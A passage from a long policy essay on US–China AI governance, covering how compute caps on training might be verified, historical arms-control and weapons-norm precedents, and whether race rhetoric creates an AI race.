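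Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own ends, so his argument addresses the fear of Chinese or American dominance but not the fear of losing control of AI. Karl Mueller adds in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. An exaggerated belief in the prize could therefore prevent a deal as effectively as an accurate one.

### What could be checked in a training run

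Verification can cover much more than the size of a training run. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board also includes in verification what a system can do and whether its developer tested it properly. Verifying a limit on training requires checking less, but how much less depends on where the limit is set.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. A run of 10^26 operations over 100 days would need about 29,000 of these chips and, with cooling, roughly 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 American homes. MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. A run of that size over the same period would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could accommodate.

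TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading American-designed AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. An international register could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, and a gap between the number sold and the number found would suggest a hidden cluster. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of exactly 16, the largest that would escape monitoring, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

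Manufacturers already have sales records, but governments have not built a register of AI chips. Many chips would already be in use when one began. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. China also makes AI chips, so a register would work only if it opened its factories to inspection too.

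**Location and power.** Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment and electrical substation. Researchers outside government already use them, together with building permits, to track the largest sites. This is the most mature method, and the closest to counting battleships. But the images do not show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers, and a cluster drawing 0.4 megawatts would hardly stand out.

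Developers can also split a training run across sites. Google trained its first Gemini models in several data centres in 2023, connected by its own fast network. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a much smaller model over the ordinary internet, using computers on three continents. That run used about 6 × 10^22 operations, far below even MIRI's ceiling. Distributed training would make a large violation harder to detect, but the developer would still have to obtain the chips.

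**Declarations.** A government could report its chips, its data centres and every large training run its companies planned. The EU's AI Act already requires similar notices from companies. Declarations alone would reveal little, and they would miss any site a government chose not to declare, but they would give inspectors claims to check. If a government declared 10,000 chips at a site that draws enough electricity for 30,000, inspectors could ask the site's owner to explain the difference.

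Inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers and examine the cables between them. Chips training one large model have to exchange enormous amounts of data, so restricting their connections restricts what a site can easily train. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the nuclear agency's methods one by one for lessons that might apply to AI. The IAEA has used seals, cameras and site visits for decades, but no international body has used them to enforce a limit on AI training.

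Even a perfect count of chips would not detect copied weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who had the weights could skip the original training run.

**Records of computation.** Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a log of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the results matched. Inspectors would not need to check every chip, because if 5% of a site's chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A sealed computer that both sides trusted could repeat the calculations and report only whether they matched, much as the missile sensor protected legal designs.

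This method is the most informative and the least mature. Its designers have to prevent developers from forging logs and account for the small differences that arise when chips repeat the same calculation. It also provides no information about chips that inspectors don't know exist.

A developer could comply with all these checks and still build a much more capable system. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run at the cap would achieve what had taken eight times as much computation when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and smaller runs are harder to detect.

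To prevent this, the MIRI draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Verifying that restriction would be far harder than counting chips, because a useful experiment may need only a small cluster, and people can develop ideas without one. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. If AI systems did the research, a data centre developing their successors might look much like one serving customers.

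Developers also improve models after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, so it resembles ordinary use of the model. The MIRI draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model, but inspectors would need to distinguish that training from ordinary use. Other gains come from giving a finished model more time to work on a problem or connecting it to better software, and a limit on training would not affect these.

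### A limit of technology or a lack of investment?

Realists can take this as evidence that the technology itself limits what states can verify. States can check a high cap fairly well, but it becomes less useful as algorithms improve. A low cap would restrain more of the dangerous systems, but enforcing it would require access that states have usually refused. On this reading, the United States and China could become much friendlier and still be unable to verify a cap low enough to be useful.

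Advocates of verification answer that the tools are immature because governments have barely paid for them. amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which calls for government support, dates the field to a paper published a month before GPT-3, about six years ago. In 2025, RAND researchers described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but noted that some of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

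The political scientist Ben Harack, with Trager and others at Oxford, analysed several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), using deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Their standard, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains it, is that one side should be able to show it is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could achieve this. Such tools would remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. However, his argument is about what engineers could build, and no pair of rival governments has yet relied on such tools.

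Nuclear testing offers a useful precedent. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground, where they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell explosions from earthquakes. The United States had begun to spend heavily on seismology a few years earlier, and decades of work by several governments eventually produced a worldwide network that can detect even quite small explosions. This investment made it possible to verify the comprehensive ban that the network was meant to support. But not every government wanted the ban, which opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force.

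The agreement on intermediate-range missiles suggests that political will can also come first. Talks between 1980 and 1983 failed partly because both sides thought inspections too dangerous. When talks resumed in 1985, American officials designed narrower inspections, and Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had been protecting their own bureaucracy more than the country's security. The factories held much the same secrets as before, but both governments judged the danger differently and had found a better way to limit it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

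The difficulty of verification therefore explains the absence of a strict limit better than the absence of any limit. Nobody can yet show that a rival has stopped improving its algorithms or holds no stolen model weights. But satellites, declarations and a modest number of inspectors could probably enforce a cap on the size of the largest data centres, if the two governments accepted the cost to their AI industries. The cap would be crude and would restrict commercial services as well as training. The naval powers also accepted a crude limit in 1922, and did not limit aircraft or armies because they could not check them.

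## Have norms kept states from weapons they could have had?

The naval powers that limited their battleships in 1922 could all have built more. States have also held back from other weapons they could have had, and realists and constructivists both claim to explain why. Realists expect restraint when a weapon is of little use, an enemy could retaliate, or a stronger power insists on it. Constructivists expect some governments to hold back even when none of these conditions applies, because they think the weapon is wrong or don't want to be the kind of state that has it.

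A state can choose not to use a weapon it has, or not to develop the weapon at all. A limit on frontier training would restrict development, but the best-known research on weapons norms is about use.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argues that a taboo against their use developed after 1945, and calls the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete". Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why the United States did not use the bomb against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald described the taboo to SGI Quarterly as a normative prohibition on using nuclear weapons.

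Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) compares four occasions on which American leaders considered nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. In each case the enemy on the battlefield had no bomb, so fear of that enemy's nuclear retaliation cannot explain a change in American behaviour. In 1945 President Truman's advisers argued about targets and timing, but hardly about whether to use the bomb. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), an article on the reasons for non-use, counts Korea among the crises in which leaders seriously considered atomic weapons.

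By then attitudes toward atomic weapons had changed enough to irritate the Eisenhower administration. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Constructivists need independent evidence of this kind, in which two men with no sympathy for the norm complained in private that it was an obstacle.

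The later cases are less clear, because nuclear weapons also promised little military benefit. Scientists who studied their use in Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1967 concluded that they would do little against scattered troops, and that Moscow or Beijing might supply North Vietnam with nuclear weapons. In 1991 General Colin Powell had his staff work out a nuclear strike on Iraqi divisions in the desert, and found that damaging even one division would take a considerable number of weapons.

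In a 2005 article, Tannenwald described how her rivals would explain the same record. Realists would say the tradition of non-use reflects the interests of the most powerful nuclear states. The United States, with the strongest conventional forces, benefits from a rule that keeps wars conventional. Rationalists would accept that the taboo exists but call it a sensible convention about a weapon nobody can defend against. Her cases show that American leaders took the norm into account, but it is less clear from them that the norm stopped a strike the generals thought worthwhile.

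### How deep the taboo goes

If Americans had internalised the taboo, they should refuse to use nuclear weapons even when they would work better. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* with a survey experiment that randomly assigned Americans to read different versions of a mock news report. In the report, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. When both had a 90% chance of success, about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly had a self-interested reason, which was fear of a precedent that might lead other states to use the bomb against America or its allies.

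*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a survey to recreate Truman's choice in a hypothetical war with Iran. YouGov surveyed a representative sample in July 2015, which Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* puts at 620 people. In the scenario, as described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), Iran kills 2,403 Americans on an aircraft carrier, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. An American invasion stalls after 10,000 deaths. The president can press on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

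| Alternative to the ground war | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| **Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians** | 67% |
| **Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians** | 55.6% |
| **Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians** | 47.7% |

The first two rows differ only in the type of weapon, so the gap of about 11 points measures aversion to nuclear weapons as such. That is small for a taboo. About 59% said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president ordered it. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that when Sagan and Valentino added a third option, a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power, 41.1% chose it and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike. Preble interprets this as a desire for vengeance, and notes that Iran was the least-liked country in a 2013 Gallup poll, so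 the result might have been different with another enemy.

However, when Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question with variations in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, they found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians. They concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger replication, which surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024. When the scenario mentioned no expected troop deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50% when it predicted 40,000 American deaths. Across all versions, respondents chose the ground war about 70% of the time. The sample was balanced by party but not representative, so the lower support doesn't prove that opinion has shifted since 2015.

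The same experiment found that people's answers depended on the options they were given. Among respondents first offered only a strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% chose it. When a strike that would kill 100,000 was added, total support for nuclear use rose to 40%. Some people who had refused to use the bomb accepted it once a smaller strike seemed mild by comparison, though a taboo should hold regardless of the other options.

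Leaders might still hold back for fear of outrage abroad. In 1950, American planners assumed that allied publics would judge nuclear use more harshly than Americans would (Schwartz 2024). Schwartz tested this assumption in the United States and India, and reported in Lawfare that people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used nuclear weapons than when their own did. Support ranged from 37% to 54%, though none of the hypothetical target countries had nuclear weapons.

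None of these surveys tested presidents, and people may take a mock news story less seriously than a decision in a real war. Tannenwald's evidence is about officials, so both bodies of research can be right. Together they suggest that the norm discourages leaders from using nuclear weapons without making their use unthinkable. If that norm weakens when 20,000 soldiers' lives are at stake, a norm restraining AI development may well weaken when a government thinks one more training run would decide a contest with its rival.

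### Poison gas

Armies have grown used to most new weapons, including the crossbow, which churchmen once condemned. Richard Price's 1997 history *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* attributes the lasting stigma against gas partly to accident. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army yet had an effective one, so governments gave up little by agreeing. Germany evaded the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers during the war. But opponents of gas could still appeal to the 1899 promise. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, though not its possession.

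European armies entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas and did not use them on the battlefield, even when Germany was collapsing. Realists attribute this to fear of retaliation and to the poor results of gas against troops with masks. Their explanation also fits the exceptions, since Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. Price points to who the victims were. Governments saw not using gas as a mark of civilised nations, and they held back least against peoples they did not consider civilised. The historical record supports both explanations.

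Denials are better evidence for the norm. Iraq refused to admit gassing Iranians in the 1980s despite abundant proof, and BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* suggests that these denials reinforced the idea that chemical weapons were aberrant. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, made the same argument after that year's chemical attack near Damascus, when both sides denied responsibility and Syria joined the treaty against chemical weapons. However, E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that the threatened military strikes did not follow and that prosecutions seemed unlikely. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had gone on using chemical weapons, so the norm had led the government to lie about their use without stopping it.

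### From not using to not having

The nuclear taboo did not prevent an arms race. The world's stock of warheads rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, during decades when nobody used one. Preczewski argues in a thesis, *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, that norms affect whether states possess nuclear weapons differently from whether they use them. A norm against using AI for some purpose, such as launching nuclear missiles, would likewise leave companies free to train ever more capable models. The distinction between having a system and using it is also less clear for AI, because a system that can act on its own might do harm during training or testing, before anyone has decided to use it.

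**Battleships.** The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (the largest warships), many still under construction. The treaty fixed American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 and stopped most new capital ship construction for ten years. Realists can explain the agreement well. The United States could outbuild everyone but Congress did not want to pay, Britain was in debt, and a fixed ratio settled the question of relative gains. The navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty hardly limited. A further agreement limited cruisers in 1930.

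The treaty's end is harder for realists to explain. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits two years later. Some Japanese admirals argued that the three-to-five ratio was better than Japan could expect from an unlimited race, since its economy was far smaller than America's. But many naval officers had come to see the ratio as an insult, and their faction won. Realists can reply that Japan wanted to dominate China and the United States stood in its way, but that ambition also came partly from Japanese politics.

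**Missile defences.** In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost defenceless against each other's missiles, because a side that could shoot down most incoming missiles might strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. The other side would build more missiles to get through the defences, the first would add more interceptors, and both would spend more and be less safe.

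Emanuel Adler, a constructivist, traces how this reasoning became policy in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He credits an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want governments to act on them. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and they spread their ideas to Soviet colleagues at scientific meetings. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack immoral, but his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later.

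Adler argues that the two governments could not have learned from anarchy or the number of missiles that defences were dangerous, so experts had to persuade them. Realists reply that the experts' advice was easy to take because the interceptors of the time worked badly, Moscow feared America's technical lead, and satellites could check compliance. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it was much stronger than Russia and wanted defences against smaller states. The experts' ideas had helped to define American interests for 30 years, but stopped doing so when the balance of power and the threats changed.

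President Nixon gave up US biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Scientists had lobbied for the decision, but it also suited the United States, which had thousands of nuclear warheads, because a cheap means of mass killing would mostly help weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

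The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. This counts against expecting other states to reciprocate when one gives up a weapon first, at least where they can pretend to comply. It also shows that when violations are hidden, a norm can appear to be respected without making anyone safer.

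The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had inspectors from the start, and chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks in July 2023. Norms, verification and low military value all favored disarmament, so it is unclear from this success which mattered most. A state can also declare only part of its stocks and hide the rest, as Syria did.

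**The spread of the bomb.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, although more than 20 others have the industry and expertise to begin developing them, according to *The war with Iran may be ushering in a new nuclear age* (Report.az, 2026, summarising Bloomberg). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most states promise not to acquire the bomb and accept inspections, while five keep theirs and promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

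A realist would expect great powers to favour such a treaty. Besides signing it, the United States protected its allies, which reduced their need for a bomb, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programmes. Sweden is a better case for constructivists. It was outside any alliance, near the Soviet Union, and well advanced in research on a bomb when it gave up the option in the 1960s. Many officers thought the bomb was a normal weapon for a modern army, but opponents inside the governing party had helped to make it seem unsuitable for a responsible neutral country. However, American officials privately expected to help Sweden if it were attacked, and some Swedes knew this.

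Events in 2026 are testing the two explanations. *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally* (Rao, 2026) reports that Poland's president has called for his country to pursue its own nuclear capabilities. In April, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization". In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (nuclear-news, 2026), Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian take this as a barely veiled nuclear threat and think any country facing it would want a deterrent. The realist explanation of past restraint will look stronger if states that doubt American protection build the bomb. If they talk about it for years and still abstain, the norm probably has some force of its own.

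### Restraint begun by researchers

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut, and other biologists feared the bacterium might escape. Researchers kept to the pause until about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned these safeguards into guidelines in 1976.

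Asilomar is the closest precedent for pacing, because the researchers stopped their own work before anyone had been harmed and without a law requiring it. Conditions for a pause were unusually good. It lasted months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants that could be withdrawn. The laboratories had no investors waiting for a product. The rules were relaxed as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

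Constructivists can cite the episode as a case of professional standards changing behaviour, and realists can say that no state had yet staked its security on the result. The Soviet Union soon did. Its scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics for weapons. The norm among researchers governed open laboratories but did not restrain a military programme that wanted the same technique.

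### Bans without the great powers

Campaigners who cannot persuade the great powers sometimes pursue a treaty without them, hoping that stigma will restrain the states that don't join. The 1997 landmine treaty is the most successful example. Most of the world's states joined, and even some that stayed outside, including the United States, used far fewer mines for years afterwards. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. Realists would have expected these countries to be the most likely to leave.

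The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids both possessing and using nuclear weapons. By the time its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). The 71 parties that are UN members make up about 37% of the UN's membership, more than the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms tend to spread quickly. No nuclear-armed state has joined. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wilson's *It’s the bomb* traces these arms-limitation agreements back to 1972.

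### Which conditions went with success

| Limit | Low military value? | Could others check? | Shared fright? | Leading power willing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships, 1922** | No | Yes | The First World War and the cost of a new race | Yes | Lasted until 1936 |
| **Missile defences, 1972** | Fairly | Yes | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 | Yes, until 2001 | Lasted 30 years |
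| **Biological weapons, 1972** | In American eyes | No | Weak | Yes | Huge secret violation |
| **Chemical weapons, 1993** | Yes | Mostly | Iraq's attacks in the 1980s | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed |
| **Spread of the bomb, 1970** | No | Partly | The Cuban missile crisis | Yes, as it kept its own | Nine nuclear states |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Not at first | In open laboratories | Among biologists | Yes, through research funding | Short pause, then safeguards |
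| **Landmines, 1997** | Moderately | Partly | Civilian injuries | No | Wide, with later departures |
| **Nuclear ban, 2017** | No | Not among nuclear states | Weak among nuclear states | No | No warheads removed |

The eight cases were chosen because they are famous, not at random, and the judgements in the table are rough. Low military value helped but was not essential, since states limited battleships even though these were the main measure of naval power. Compliance with the ABM Treaty could be verified, while compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention could not, although the same two governments signed both within weeks of each other. Every limit that bound the great powers had a leading power willing to accept it, but that is almost true by definition. The reasons for that willingness still need explaining, and they ranged from cost at the Washington naval conference to expert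 persuasion over missile defences.

Like battleships, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and a cap on them would probably push competition elsewhere, as the naval treaty pushed it into cruisers. But governments were the only customers for battleships and could scrap them by cutting a budget. AI companies have millions of paying customers, so a cap would cost far more than it saved. Research that makes training more efficient is much harder to check, so it looks more like the Soviet germ programme.

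Experts may also find it harder to persuade both governments about AI than they did about missile defences. McNamara could work out his argument on paper from the number and accuracy of known missiles. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system that way, and experts disagree widely about it. Nuclear diplomats could also point to Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. If it took a real loss of control to frighten both governments about AI, it might then be too late for a treaty.

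The NPT is the easiest of these bargains to imagine for AI, because the strongest states gave up the least under it. An AI version would keep dangerous models from third parties, which is the kind of agreement realists expect first. It would be binding and useful, but it would not limit the two countries where most frontier training takes place.

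## Does calling AI a race help to create one?

Many American politicians and executives describe the United States and China, where most frontier training takes place, as being in a race that one of them must win. Some scholars think this description has helped create the race. The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

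If the AI race is like that bank run, governments are refusing limits on training because of a belief they need not have held, and constructivists have a strong case. Merton's definition requires that the belief be false at first and that it cause the behaviour that makes it true.

### From a description to a race

The process would begin when American officials and companies said that China was racing to dominate AI. The US government would then spend more on AI and restrict what China could buy. Chinese officials would conclude that Washington meant to hold their country back, so they would spend more too and try to do without American technology. Americans would point to this response as proof that they had been right.

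Whether calling AI a race can help to create one depends on the payoffs. In the illustrative game with a 10% chance of catastrophe, suppose that speeches and budgets lowered a government's estimate of the chance that its rival would hold back from 80% to 70%. The estimate would then be below the 75% threshold, and the government would race. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the government would race whatever it expected its rival to do, so speeches would not change its decision.

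A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes a similar distinction. Many people may be building AI very fast even though speed is not their best selfish strategy. Someone who cites the race as a reason to risk other people's lives is assuming that speed is the best selfish strategy.

Experiments give some support to the idea that one side's precautions make the other suspicious. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. In both publics they found signs of the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which each side sees its own moves as defensive and doesn't realise how they look to the other. They also found that scholars had overstated the benefits of the usual remedy, imagining the rival's point of view, and that it can backfire if people feel the rival threatens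 their country's identity or goals. The surveys covered ordinary citizens and did not ask about AI, so the results show only that the mechanism is plausible.

### Evidence that the race began as a story

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and suggested ways of talking about AI that would encourage cooperation. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They warned about what the rhetoric might do before there was much evidence of its effects.

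In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made the bolder claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion with approval.

Much of the evidence comes from Chinese policy. In The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that China's leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses mainly on spreading AI through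 industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The government had also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

This is good evidence that the belief was exaggerated, but it makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. American companies began warning of an AI race with China in about 2017. If China had still not joined a race by the spring of 2026, those warnings had not created one. Rendall and colleagues warn more cautiously that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

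The belief also had some basis. Transformer dates American fears of losing to China from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Other Chinese decisions suggest that Beijing treats AI as a security matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

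A few signs suggest that American language has affected debate in China. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, of the American think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. A single remark proves little, and Chinese officials might have rejected those rules anyway, but the theory predicts this kind of effect. The plan's content was less aggressive than its framing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* found only three substantive references to China in it.

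Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is more interested in what the story does to regulation. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. If two governments hold this belief, each one's deregulation becomes a reason for the other to deregulate. He accepts that AI raises real security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. It would do so only if three things were true:

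- A lead in AI lasts long enough to be worth having.
- Regulation slows companies down substantially.
- The gain in security from moving faster exceeds the harm from having fewer safeguards.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Against the second, he relies heavily on research into environmental rules, some of which encouraged firms to invent cleaner technology. This research is a weak guide to a cap on frontier training, because the cap would be meant to slow companies down. On the third, he argues that unregulated models would help hostile states and terrorists as well as the models' makers.

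His evidence for the influence of race talk consists of public statements. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China. But senators heard this argument daily and still voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium.

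*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by academics, former officials and others. Its publisher, the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, says the race framing matters more for its self-fulfilling power than for its accuracy. Verity Harding, who led the project, thinks that competition over AI is inevitable but that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressure, as much as real need, has locked states into competitions.

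Another essay, *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), suggests that observers wrongly assume governments are in the same position as the leading AI developers, which are fighting over market share, where one firm's gain is close to another's loss. These essays rely mainly on history and experience. Their parallels make it easier to believe that calling AI a race helps to create one, but they do not separate the effect of language from everything else that was happening between the United States and China.

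### Chips, money and the gap between the two countries

A realist would say that talk of a race describes a competition that would exist anyway. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the simplest version of this view, which is that states are investing in AI because it could greatly increase their power.

**The capability gap.** Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a common set of tests, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is about a fifth lower but more than the other open models it compared (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). Abiri's 2% came from an older, different measure, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the gap has widened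 since.

People also disagree about how much a lead in AI matters. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that most experts put the American lead at between a few months and a couple of years, but called it largely meaningless because innovations spread so quickly. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, likewise finds that open models have consistently come close to the frontier within months. The same measurement could therefore support a realist if leads in AI compound, or a critic of the race story if followers can always catch up.

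Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Chinese developers have much less money. Transformer notes that Zhipu, one of the few whose leaders talk openly about AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

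Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and argues that only money and physical resources restrain either. The company race would presumably continue even if China gave up AI, because the firms would still be competing for customers. The $725 billion is therefore poor evidence of rivalry between states.

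Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. If this explanation is right, that belief has already led to the construction of data centres that will remain even if investors change their minds.

Ideas about AI can also come from material conditions. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to put everything into larger training runs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's emphasis on useful applications may therefore reflect these shortages, and might change if its laboratories could get more chips. This makes Chinese policy documents weaker evidence of Chinese intentions.

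**Export controls.** In October 2022, the United States imposed broad restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Beliefs about advanced AI played some part in this decision. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, traces the policy to a small group of officials with ties to research institutes that had been studying the risks of advanced AI. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the Biden administration came to think AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, which made slowing China down seem more urgent.

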